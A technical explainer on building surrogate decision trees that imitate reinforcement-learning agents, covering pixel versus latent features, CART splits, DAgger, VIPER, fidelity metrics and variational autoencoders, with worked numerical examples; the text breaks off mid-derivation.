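# Surrogate decision trees for explaining reinforcement-learning agents on learned latent features

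## What is a surrogate decision tree, and why not build it on pixels?

A surrogate decision tree is a decision tree trained to imitate a machine-learning system that is too complicated to read directly. In reinforcement learning, that system is an agent, a program that has learned by trial and error to play a game or control a machine. The agent is usually a neural network with thousands of weights, and nobody can follow a decision through them. A tree decides by a chain of yes-or-no tests, so a person can read it in place of the network, provided the two behave alike. Some papers call it a mimic tree, and many call the training "distillation."

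Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) say in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that the main difficulty with any surrogate is balancing fidelity (how closely its outputs match the agent's) against readability. For agents that play from screen images, much of that difficulty comes from the pixels.

### The agent and its game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The *state* is a complete description of the game at one moment, including the positions of the ball and paddle, the ball's velocity and the bricks still standing. An agent often receives only part of this. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents commonly receive several recent frames stacked together. Such a partial view is called an observation, but OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory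 course, points out that the field's notation often puts "state" where "observation" would be correct. We use "state" in this looser sense too.

An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as left, right or stay. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. For a given state, it either always gives the same action or draws one at random with fixed probabilities. Breaking a brick earns a reward, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards weighted less.

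Suppose the ball is falling toward the left of the screen. If the agent moves left now and then follows its policy, it can expect 6 more points; if it stays, 3; if it moves right, 1. These numbers are *action values*, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. The *state value* V(s) is the return to expect from simply following the policy. If the policy moves left 60 percent of the time and picks each of the other actions 20 percent of the time, then V(s) = 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.4. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

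A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Moving left has an advantage of +1.6, staying −1.4 and moving right −3.4. Subtracting V(s) removes whatever makes the whole situation good or bad and leaves only the comparison between actions. For an agent that always takes its best action, V(s) would be 6, and the best action would have an advantage of exactly zero. A surrogate tree can imitate either the agent's choice of action or the advantages. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) trains its tree to imitate advantages. Its experiments also provide the main comparison between pixels and learned features.

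### How a tree reaches a prediction

A decision tree makes a prediction from a list of numbers, called features. Each internal node, or split, compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right. The input moves down the tree until it reaches a *leaf*, which holds a prediction. Each split adds one leaf, so a tree with 40 splits has 41 leaves.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from LunarLander, a game in which a small craft has to land softly between two flags. The root of the tree tests whether vertical velocity is at most −0.05. A craft falling at −0.58 passes and goes left. The next node tests whether angular velocity is at most 0.02, and the craft passes again with a value of −0.05. The third node tests whether vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and leads to a leaf that predicts "fire main engine." Any craft that passes the third test has also passed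 the first, so the rule on this path is to fire the main engine if the craft is falling at 0.1 or faster and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. The figure shows a simplified version of the surrogate, however, because Qian and colleagues cut the printed tree to three levels for legibility. They computed their scores on the full tree.

The number of leaves is the usual measure of a tree's size, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses it as a proxy for interpretability. The proxy is rough, but *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that explanations from a tree with no limit on its growth can overwhelm the person who reads them. Meaningful features alone do not keep a tree small. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees split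 on quantities such as the distance to the nearest target, yet they have about 1,801 leaves at a depth of 15 and about 4,201 at a depth of 20. A reader can check any one decision of the smaller tree in at most 15 steps, but would have to take in about 1,800 rules to understand the whole policy.

Two other structures have similar names. Mern and colleagues use trees that branch over the actions an agent may take from one starting state onward, so each tree shows likely futures from that state. The trees discussed here instead take any state and return a prediction for it. In a *soft* decision tree, each node weighs all the features at once and outputs a probability of going right, whereas each node in an ordinary, or "hard", tree tests a single feature. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares soft and hard trees that imitate a trained agent.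 From here on, "tree" without an adjective means a hard tree.

### A surrogate is not the player

Researchers also train trees to play games directly. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a separate module extracts meaningful features from the image, and reinforcement learning then adjusts a tree that chooses the actions. Because this tree plays the game itself instead of imitating a network, there is no question of how faithfully it represents the player's decisions.

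Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) argue for this direct route in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. They object that distillation loses information between the model that training optimizes and the tree that people read. They add that distilled trees tend to grow large to limit this loss. They put the trees of VIPER, a well-known distillation method, at 1,000 nodes, compared with an average of 50 for their own directly trained trees.

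How much the objection matters depends on what the tree is for. Someone who needs a readable controller has good reason to train a tree directly and skip the network. But a tree trained this way may learn a different strategy from an existing agent's, so it does little to explain how that agent behaves. A surrogate is better suited to that purpose, and the mismatch that Marton and colleagues describe then becomes an error in the explanation, which has to be measured.

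### Rules instead of highlighted pixels

The more familiar way to explain an agent that plays from images is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels of a frame that most affect the network's output. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) object that a person has to inspect these maps frame by frame, which does not scale to large amounts of play. Liu and colleagues add that each map covers only one input, and that maps for different inputs are hard to keep consistent.

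Each path through a tree is a rule that covers every state meeting its conditions. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to pass between pillars, the saliency map and the tree gave broadly the same result, that the distance between bird and pillar matters most. The tree also gave a direction and a threshold. One of its first splits separates off the states in which the bird is close to the upper pillar, and in those states moving down has a larger advantage. A reader can use that rule to make a prediction about a new frame, though how well the rule describes the agent depends on the tree's fidelity.

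### What goes wrong on pixels

In a simplified example, the screen is a single row of 80 pixels. A ball lights exactly one pixel, and the agent moves left if the ball is in the left half and right otherwise.

A tree whose features are the pixels has to test one pixel at a time. It checks whether pixel 1 is bright and moves left if it is. Otherwise it checks pixel 2, and so on up to pixel 40. If none of these is bright, the ball must be on the right. This takes 40 splits and 41 leaves. Reordering the tests doesn't help. Only one pixel is ever bright, so a "no" rules out a single position, and the branch where every test comes out "no" has to rule out all 40 positions on one side before its leaf can be correct for every position that reaches it. A tree with only 10 splits picks the agent's action in 50 of the 80 positions, or 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing "right" every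 time.

If the tree receives the ball's coordinate x, it needs one split, on whether x is at most 40. It then has two leaves and matches the agent in all 80 positions.

The gap widens on a full screen. Sieusahai and Guzdial work with frames reduced to 105 by 80 pixels, or 8,400 in all. If a one-pixel ball could appear anywhere in such a frame, the same left-or-right policy would take 4,200 pixel tests but still only one test on the coordinate. Objects in real games cover several pixels, which reduces the number of tests. In the 80-pixel row, a ball four pixels wide would bring the 40 tests down to ten. Even so, the trees that Liu and colleagues grew on raw input with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, were large, with 1,007 leaves for Flappy Bird, 705 for Space Invaders and 642 for Assault.

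Besides being large, a pixel tree learns nothing about pixel 8 from what happens at pixel 7. If the ball never appeared at pixel 8 in the training data, the tree won't test that pixel and will send the ball down the wrong branch. The coordinate tree handles the unseen position correctly. The pixel tree's tests are also hard to read, because a threshold on one pixel's brightness means something only to a reader who knows which object tends to pass through that spot. Sieusahai and Guzdial say that using raw pixels as features would make meaningful interpretation impossible. They suggest that a human expert asked to explain a Breakout strategy would talk about the ball and the paddle.

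Soft trees offer a way around the size problem. In the 80-pixel game, one soft node with positive weights on the left half and negative weights on the right would replace all 40 splits, but the reader would have to interpret 80 weights instead of one threshold. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes displays that draw each soft node as a heatmap, and reports that deeper soft trees come closer to the agent's performance but are harder to interpret.

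### Encoders, latent features and objects

Games seldom provide the ball's coordinate, so it has to be derived from the pixels. An *encoder* is a neural network that turns a frame into a much shorter list of numbers, each of which is a *latent feature*. The encoder in Qian and colleagues' Atari experiments takes four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, and returns 16. Training determines what the 16 numbers represent, without anyone specifying it. A common choice is the encoder from a variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing frames and then reconstructing them.

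A compressed input can still require a large tree. Suppose an encoder for the 80-pixel game returns one number per frame. If that number rises steadily as the ball moves right, a single split is enough, whatever the scale, because the threshold can be set anywhere. If the number is the ball's distance from the center, positions on the left and right share the same values, and no tree can recover the policy. A third encoder might give every position its own number but in shuffled order. This preserves all the information, but a tree would need 40 splits on average to separate left from right, as many as it needed on pixels. A useful latent feature has to keep the information the agent relied on and order it so that a threshold can separate the actions.

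An *object-level representation* describes the frame as a set of objects, each with its own features. Liu and colleagues trained a network that divides a Flappy Bird frame into background, pillars and bird, and encodes each part separately. One of the bird's latent features tracked its vertical distance from a pillar. Sieusahai and Guzdial find objects without learning, by grouping neighboring pixels of the same color, and use the objects' positions and velocities directly as features.

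Building the tree on latent features can make it smaller but fit the agent less closely, so whether the trade-off is worthwhile has to be tested. When Liu and colleagues used CART on Flappy Bird, replacing raw input with the features of a variational autoencoder shrank the tree from 1,007 leaves to 212. Its fit to the agent's advantages also fell, from 0.0851 to 0.0725 on a score where higher is better. They suggest that some latent features may not distinguish states well enough to predict action values. This could happen because an encoder trained to reconstruct frames adds very little error by omitting, for example, a ball that fills one pixel in 8,400, even when the agent must track that ball to play.

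The other drawback is that a latent feature has no name until someone gives it one. Qian and colleagues' tree for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man has the same form as their LunarLander tree. Its example path tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, then whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends at action 7. Readers can follow this path but learn almost nothing about the game from it. Qian and colleagues concede that the extracted features lack explicit meaning, and hope that models trained on both images and text will supply features with explicit meaning. Liu and colleagues assign meanings by changing one latent feature at a time and observing how the reconstructed image changes, but they caution that a clear meaning isn't guaranteed for every feature in every game.

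## How is a tree fitted to an agent, and how is its fidelity measured?

To build a surrogate tree, a researcher lets the trained agent play, records each state with the agent's response, and runs a tree-building algorithm on the records. To measure fidelity, the researcher has the agent play new episodes and compares the tree's outputs with the agent's on states not used to fit the tree. The procedure is the same whether the tree's inputs are pixels, coordinates or latent features.

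The recorded response can be the agent's action, or a number such as an action value or an advantage. A classification tree predicts actions, and each leaf holds one action or a probability for every action. A regression tree predicts numbers, and each leaf usually holds the average of the training values that reached it. To play the game with regression trees, one predicts a value for every action and chooses the action with the highest value. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) does this with a separate tree for each action.

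They also compare states recorded over the agent's whole training with states from play by the finished agent. The training record covers a lot of the game but includes many states that only a beginner would reach. In both cases, the finished agent supplies the values the tree has to predict.

### How CART chooses a split

CART (classification and regression trees) dates from 1984 and is still the usual way to grow a surrogate. It starts with all the recorded states in one group. For each feature, it tries every threshold that separates two neighboring values and measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. It keeps the split that reduces the mixture most across all features, then repeats the search inside each group until the tree reaches a size limit or further splits reduce the mixture too little.

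For actions, the usual measure of mixture is Gini impurity. If p_a is the share of states in a group where the agent takes action a, then

Gini = 1 − Σ_a p_a²

The impurity is zero if the agent takes the same action throughout the group, and 0.5 if it takes two actions equally often. The gain from a split is the group's impurity minus the average impurity of its two parts, weighted by their sizes. For numerical values, variance takes the place of impurity, and the gain is the *variance reduction*:

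gain = Var(group) − (n_L/n) × Var(left part) − (n_R/n) × Var(right part)

where n, n_L and n_R are the numbers of states in the group and its two parts.

Here are ten invented states from a paddle game. The only feature is the ball's horizontal distance from the paddle, which is negative when the ball is to the left.

| Distance | −9 | −7 | −5 | −4 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
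| Agent's action | left | left | left | left | right | right | left | right | right | right |
| Advantage of moving left | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

The agent moves left in five states and right in five, so the impurity is 0.5. The threshold with the largest gain is −3. The four states below it are all lefts, with an impurity of 0. The six above it contain one left and five rights, with an impurity of 1 − (1/6)² − (5/6)² = 0.28. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.17, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33. A threshold at 0 has a gain of only 0.18, because it puts four lefts and one right on one side and one left and four rights on the other, which leaves each side with an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32.

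The advantages, which have mean 0 and variance 8.2, also give the split at −3. Below −3 their mean is 3 and their variance is 1; above it, their mean is −2 and their variance is 3. The weighted average variance is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so the split reduces variance by 6.0, compared with 4.84 for the threshold at 0. One state, at distance 3, is still in the wrong leaf. If the ball is traveling left then, a further split on its velocity could separate that state from the rest.

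Choosing splits by counting errors can overlook useful ones. Suppose a group has 80 states where the agent stays still and 20 where it moves left, and a split separates off 40 of the still states. Predicting "stay" gives 20 errors before the split, and it is still the best prediction on both sides afterward, so the error count doesn't change. Gini impurity, however, falls from 0.32 to 0.27, because one side is now pure. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for the general case in which some errors matter more than others. It avoids the problem by using entropy, −Σ p log p, which also falls when a group becomes purer.

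CART never revises an earlier split, so a threshold that looks best when it is chosen may lead to a larger tree than necessary. Some later methods search over whole sequences of splits instead.

### What happens when the tree plays

A tree can fit the agent's log closely and still play badly. The log contains only states reached by an agent that plays well. Once the tree makes a mistake, it may reach a state unlike any in its training data, where it is likely to make another. This mismatch between the training states and the states met in use is called *distribution shift*.

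Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that if an imitator errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, its extra loss over an episode of T steps can be as large as T²ε, when the loss at each step is at most 1. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10, whereas an imitator that stayed among the expert's states would make 0.1 mistakes per episode on average. Assuming that every step after the first mistake is also a mistake gives about 5.

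Their experiments show how this happens. In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumps well before reaching an obstacle. A controller that learned only from the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because its data had no example of what to do there. More data of the same kind didn't help. Extra laps by the human expert in a kart-racing game didn't help either, because the laps were nearly all alike. The imitators were linear models, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of model.

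### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation," which collects states from the imitator's own play. Applied to a tree, it works like this:

1. Let the agent play, and record its action in each state.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree play, and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute the action the agent would have taken in each of those states, and add these pairs to the records.
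5. Fit a new tree to everything collected so far, and return to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the researcher keeps the tree that does best in validation. The agent can take over some of the moves in step 3 during the early rounds, when the tree is still poor. In the kart game, the controller trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

DAgger requires an agent that can be queried in any state, which is easy when the agent is a neural network on the same computer. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared DAgger with plain copying across trees, linear models and small neural networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, the imitators trained with DAgger earned higher returns.

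The extra states can make the tree less useful as an explanation, though. Li and colleagues object that these states affect the tree's structure even though the agent might never encounter some of them. A tree of limited size then has fewer splits left for the agent's ordinary play. A reader needs those states in the data to learn how the agent would recover from a disturbance, but may be better off without them when asking how it normally plays.

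### VIPER

Plain DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the tree and the agent. In many states of Breakout, the choice of action hardly matters because the ball is far away, but in a few states the wrong move loses the ball. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama built VIPER to make the tree more accurate in those few states (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, 2018). They also constructed a game in which a policy that matches the agent in all but one state gets no reward.

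VIPER follows the DAgger loop but resamples the records before it fits each tree. It draws a state with a probability proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

This weight is the loss from taking the worst action and then following the agent's policy. For example, suppose an agent always picks its best action, and its action values are 6, 3 and 1 in one state and 6, 5.9 and 5.8 in another. The weights are 5 and 0.2, so the first state is 25 times as likely to appear in the resampled data. CART then runs unchanged, and a tree with few splits tends to use them where errors lose a lot of reward.

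Some agents produce only action probabilities and no action values (Q). For these agents, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of Q, but Kohler and colleagues leave the weighting out.

The main test was the Atari game Pong. The agent was a neural network that played from pixels, but the tree received positions and velocities extracted from the images. VIPER needed 769 nodes (385 leaves) to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Because the features already had meanings, the result shows what weighting adds when the inputs are good, but not how VIPER would do with learned features.

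*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, do not offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree can approximate the agent well, the extracted tree will perform poorly however the training data are sampled.

The weight is also crude, since it depends on the worst action and ignores the one the tree chose. In the state with values 6, 3 and 1, VIPER gives both wrong actions the same importance. Li and colleagues instead use the advantage as the penalty, so staying gets a penalty of 3 and moving right gets 5. Their method can work from the agent's log alone, without letting the tree play. But it needs a larger tree to fit the same data, so when the tree has to stay small, they add a fixed penalty for every disagreement with the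 agent.

### Linear models in the leaves

A regression tree with one number per leaf approximates a slope by a staircase. If the advantage of moving left falls steadily as the ball moves right, the tree needs many leaves to follow it. Liu, Schulte and colleagues put a linear model in each leaf, so that a leaf predicts

Q(s, a) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the features of the state. They call the result a linear model U-tree, after an earlier tree-based learning method. The tree takes in transitions in batches and adjusts the weights in each leaf by gradient descent. If the error in a leaf stops improving enough, the leaf splits at the threshold that leaves the least variance in the agent's values.

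In the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, with data from the agent's training, CART grew 55,531 leaves and had a typical error of 34.4, while the linear model U-tree had 658 leaves and an error of 27.4. On the other two games, Mountain Car and Flappy Bird, M5, an older method that can also put linear models in its leaves, had smaller errors and fewer leaves than the U-tree. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the U-tree imitates the agent substantially better than all five baselines. The U-tree's advantage on those two games was in how well it played.

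Leaf counts also make this design look simpler than it is. The Flappy Bird input has 6,400 pixel features, so one leaf can hold 6,401 weights, whereas a CART leaf holds a single number. Liu, Schulte and colleagues summarize the tree by scoring each feature on the variance its splits remove, raising the score if its weight is large. For image inputs, they highlight the highest-scoring pixels, which produces something much like a saliency map.

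### Measures of fidelity

For a tree that predicts actions, the simplest measure is *action agreement*, which some papers call accuracy or consistency:

agreement = (number of test states where the tree picks the agent's action) / (number of test states)

After the one split in the worked example, the tree agrees with the agent in nine of the ten states. Testing the tree requires new states, but the arithmetic is the same.

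If the agent's policy is random, agreement on the most likely action hides differences in the probabilities. *Cross-entropy* includes them:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ_s Σ_a p_agent(a | s) × log p_tree(a | s)

where N is the number of test states. Lower is better. Suppose the agent moves left with probability 0.6 and takes each of two other actions with probability 0.2. A leaf with the same probabilities scores 0.95, using natural logarithms. A leaf with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 1.26, although both leaves favor moving left. Even a perfect imitation scores 0.95 here, because the score cannot fall below the randomness in the agent's own policy. If a leaf assigns zero probability to an action that the agent sometimes takes, the score is infinite, so some smoothing is necessary.

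For action values and advantages, the common measure is *root mean squared error*, or RMSE:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ_s (tree's value − agent's value)²]

In the worked example, a one-leaf tree has an RMSE of √8.2 ≈ 2.86, and the split reduces it to √2.2 ≈ 1.48. RMSE is in the units of the game's reward, so it cannot be compared between games. For example, CART's errors of 34.4 on Cart Pole and 0.036 on Flappy Bird do not show which tree is more faithful.

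The variance reduction of a whole tree extends the formula for one split to all the leaves:

variance reduction = Var(all values) − Σ_leaves (n_leaf/N) × Var(values in the leaf)

On the training data, this number can only rise or stay the same as the tree grows, and with a leaf for every distinct state it equals the full variance. *Variance reduction per leaf* divides it by the number of leaves to reward small trees. The two-leaf tree above scores 6.0/2 = 3.0. A tree with ten leaves would fit all ten states exactly but score only 8.2/10 = 0.82. The ratio favors trees that stop early because the first few splits usually remove the most variance. A high score therefore does not guarantee a close fit. Reporting the ratio alongside the total reduction avoids this problem.

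The tree's *return* over an episode of T steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, measures how well it plays, but a tree can match the agent's return with a different strategy. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, divide the tree's return by the agent's and look for a ratio close to 1. This ratio can mislead when returns are negative. In Liu, Schulte and colleagues' study, the agent scored −126.43 on Mountain Car and the linear model U-tree scored −154.57, a ratio of 1.22, which suggests an improvement even though the tree did worse. Kohler and colleagues avoid this problem by placing returns on a scale from a random player's return to the agent's.

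### Baselines for agreement

An agreement score means little without knowing how often the agent takes its most common action. Suppose an agent does nothing in 800 of 1,000 test states, moves left in 100 and moves right in 100. A tree with a single leaf that always predicts "do nothing" agrees with the agent 80 percent of the time but does not explain when the agent moves.

Against this baseline, a tree with 85 percent agreement has closed only a quarter of the gap to perfect imitation:

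(0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

A tree that gets every "do nothing" and every "left" correct but never predicts "right" still scores 900 out of 1,000, or 90 percent. Reporting agreement separately for each action would show the failure, with scores of 100, 100 and 0 percent. VIPER's resampling addresses a related problem during training, but a rare action isn't necessarily an important one, so the test still needs a baseline.

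### Frames from the same episode

The choice of test states can inflate any of these scores. Games run at many frames per second, so consecutive frames look almost the same, and the agent usually takes the same action in them. If a researcher pools all the frames and sets aside a random 20 percent for testing, a test frame in the middle of an episode has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) of having at least one immediate neighbor in the training set. A tree with enough leaves can then score well by memorizing individual moments from the training data, without learning a rule that works in a new game.

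This is a form of *leakage* between training and test data, and it especially favors large trees because they can store more. Putting each episode entirely in the training or test set prevents it, as does testing on fresh episodes. If the game and the agent are both deterministic, the fresh episodes also need different starting conditions, or they will repeat the old frames exactly.

Liu, Schulte and colleagues used two test procedures. For data from the agent's training, they used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the transitions into ten parts and tests on each in turn. They do not mention keeping episodes whole. For data from the finished agent, they trained on 30,000 consecutive transitions and tested on another 10,000, which leaves at most a small overlap where the two blocks meet. They do not compare the two kinds of split on the same data, so it is unknown how much any overlap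 between training and test episodes inflated their scores.

### Size and simulatability

The number of leaves reflects the effort of reading a whole tree, and the depth reflects the effort of following one decision. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches any prediction in 10 tests, while the pixel tree for the row of 80 pixels has 41 leaves but needs up to 40 tests.

Kohler and colleagues use this distinction to evaluate *simulatability*, meaning how easily a person could work out a policy's action from a state. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program.

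Raw computing time would be a misleading measure of a policy's simplicity, because software runs some models with heavily optimized routines. One study therefore "unfolds" each policy into a plain Python program in which every multiplication and comparison is a separate step. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same simplicity scores despite very different numbers of parameters. The study produced roughly 40,000 policies this way and found that no type of model had the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task.

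These measures make comparisons between trees and other models fairer, and they are far cheaper than user studies. They don't account for what the features mean, so a test on an unnamed latent feature gets about the same score as a test on vertical velocity.

### Extraction methods since 2023

Newer methods differ mainly in what they reward during fitting. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER pursues reward at the expense of fidelity. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return when the tree's action probabilities differ from the agent's:

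score = return − η × (agent's probability − tree's probability)²

A larger η puts more emphasis on fidelity. After each round, FIPE keeps the new tree only if it scores better than the old one on this measure. It stores at most ten candidates.

FIPE was tested on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, using features such as health and distance to the enemy. With three units on each side, its tree reached 89 percent agreement with the agent, compared with 72 percent for DAgger and 66 percent for VIPER. With eight units on each side, FIPE's lead nearly disappeared, with 79 percent agreement compared with 77 percent for both older methods. In that larger battle, VIPER's tree won fewer than 1 percent of its games and DAgger's won 23 percent, despite their nearly equal agreement. The agreement formula doesn't correct for how often the agent takes its most common action, so the scores may overstate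 how much of the agent's strategy the trees captured.

ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, handles agents whose actions are continuous, such as the force on a car's accelerator. It grows a tree with linear models in its leaves inside a DAgger loop. The tree's splits are *oblique*, meaning each compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so one split can follow a diagonal boundary that an ordinary tree would need many splits to approximate. ORCAID then removes features that contribute little and merges similar leaves.

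Before fitting, it also groups the visited states into clusters and samples around the cluster centers with a little random noise. This stops common states from dominating the fit, but the training data no longer reflect how often the agent meets each situation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report fidelity as mean squared error (the square of RMSE), performance as the ratio of returns, and size as the number of parameters, which includes the weights inside splits and leaves that a leaf count would miss. They report better results than existing methods on nine control tasks.

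*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a seminar project by Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), handles distribution shift and diagonal boundaries more simply. They added noise to the agent's actions while recording its play, so the log included recoveries from near failure. They also gave the tree an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, a sum engineers use to anticipate where the pole is heading. With a depth limit of seven, the tree balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

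The tree still behaved differently from the agent. It switched the force back and forth rapidly where the agent adjusted it smoothly, and Al-Tamari and Kadour count these reversals as a separate measure of control quality. They also make an error in describing stability, reporting that the pole swings to about 0.5 radians yet stays within a failure limit of 0.209. It is still plausible that the extra feature helps, since it lets a single threshold act as a diagonal split. They could define that feature by hand because the state already contained the angle and the velocity. An agent that plays from image frames receives neither, so an encoder has to learn features from the images.

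## How does a variational autoencoder make features that a tree can split on?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks, an encoder that turns a frame into latent features and a decoder that rebuilds the frame from them. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the design. After training both networks together on recorded frames, a researcher can run the encoder on every frame in the agent's log and give CART the resulting latent features in place of the pixels. The decoder can then help show what a latent feature represents.

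Ordinary VAE training makes no use of the agent's actions, so nothing in it ensures that a threshold on one latent will separate them.

### One training step

1. The encoder takes a frame x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent feature.
2. For each latent, the program draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and computes z = μ + σε.
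3. The decoder takes the sampled values z and produces a frame.
4. The program adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the means and standard deviations, and adjusts both networks to reduce the total.

If μ is 1.2, σ is 0.1 and ε is −0.5, the decoder receives μ + σε = 1.15. Writing the sample this way confines the randomness to ε, which doesn't depend on either network. Training can then compute how a small change in μ or σ would change the loss.

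The noise added to the latent values prevents the decoder from distinguishing two frames whose values are nearly the same. The loss is lower if such frames look alike, so training tends to place similar frames close together. This helps a tree because a threshold on a latent value then separates one group of similar frames from another.

### The evidence lower bound

A VAE assumes that every frame arises in two stages. First come the latent values, from a fixed distribution called the *prior*, p(z), usually a standard normal for each latent. Then comes the frame, from a distribution p(x|z) that the decoder defines. Training should make the recorded frames as probable as possible, but the probability of one frame, p(x), adds up contributions from every possible z, which takes too long to compute. Kingma and Welling instead maximize a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, the *evidence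 lower bound*:

log p(x) ≥ E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The first term is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the actual frame, averaged over samples of z. If the decoder models pixels as normally distributed with variance s², this term is minus the squared pixel error divided by 2s², plus a constant.

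The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For a standard normal prior it is

KL = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²)

where j runs over the latents. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every frame costs nothing and carries no information. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 costs 3.8 nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The training loss is the negative of the whole bound, so it adds reconstruction error and KL penalty.

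### What β does

A β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a weight β, and β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent as a noisy channel and the KL term as an upper limit on the information the latent carries per frame. A larger β penalizes that information more heavily.

They trained both versions on images of a single blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the model spread the two coordinates over four latents. Small changes in a latent usually moved the spot a little, but at some values the spot jumped. With β = 150, the model used two latents and the spot moved smoothly. The smooth version is better for a tree because each jump may require another threshold. But high values of β usually make reconstructions less accurate, since less information reaches the decoder.

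Burgess and colleagues therefore also tried penalizing departures from a target amount of information, C, which they raised during training. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) includes the same kind of term, β × |KL − C|.

### Should the tree receive the mean or a sample?

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) say in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the mean is the usual choice of feature. Liu and colleagues instead use samples as the input to their trees.

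The mean is generally better than a sample for an explanation, because the same frame then always follows the same rule. Suppose a tree splits a latent at 0, and the encoder gives a frame a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A sample would fall below 0 in 31 percent of draws, so the frame would sometimes follow one rule and sometimes another.

The means need to be checked for correlation, however, even in VAE variants that add penalties meant to make the latents independent. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally reduced the correlation among samples but increased it among means, except in a variant that penalizes correlation between the means directly. If two features are highly correlated, splitting on either one gives CART almost the same gain, so a small change in the data can change which one appears in the tree.

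CART's splits also don't depend on the scale of a feature. It can split on a mean that varies only between −0.01 and 0.01, even when σ is close to 1 and noise obscures the difference before it reaches the decoder. Varying that latent would not visibly change the reconstruction. Removing latents with a KL near zero before fitting the tree avoids such splits.

### Why the direction of a latent matters

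Each split tests one feature, so a tree can only cut the latent space at right angles to an axis. If one latent tracks the ball's horizontal position and another its vertical position, a tree needs only two leaves to represent an agent that moves left when the ball is in the left half of the screen.

Now rotate the two latents by 45 degrees. Each new latent is an equal mixture of horizontal and vertical position, and the agent's boundary runs diagonally between the axes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the new latents u and v are spread evenly over a unit square and that the agent moves left wherever v is greater than u. The tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase:

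- It cuts the square into m vertical strips of width 1/m and splits each strip once on v, which makes 2m leaves.
- Each strip contains two misclassified triangles. Their short sides are 1/(2m) long, so each has an area of 1/(8m²).
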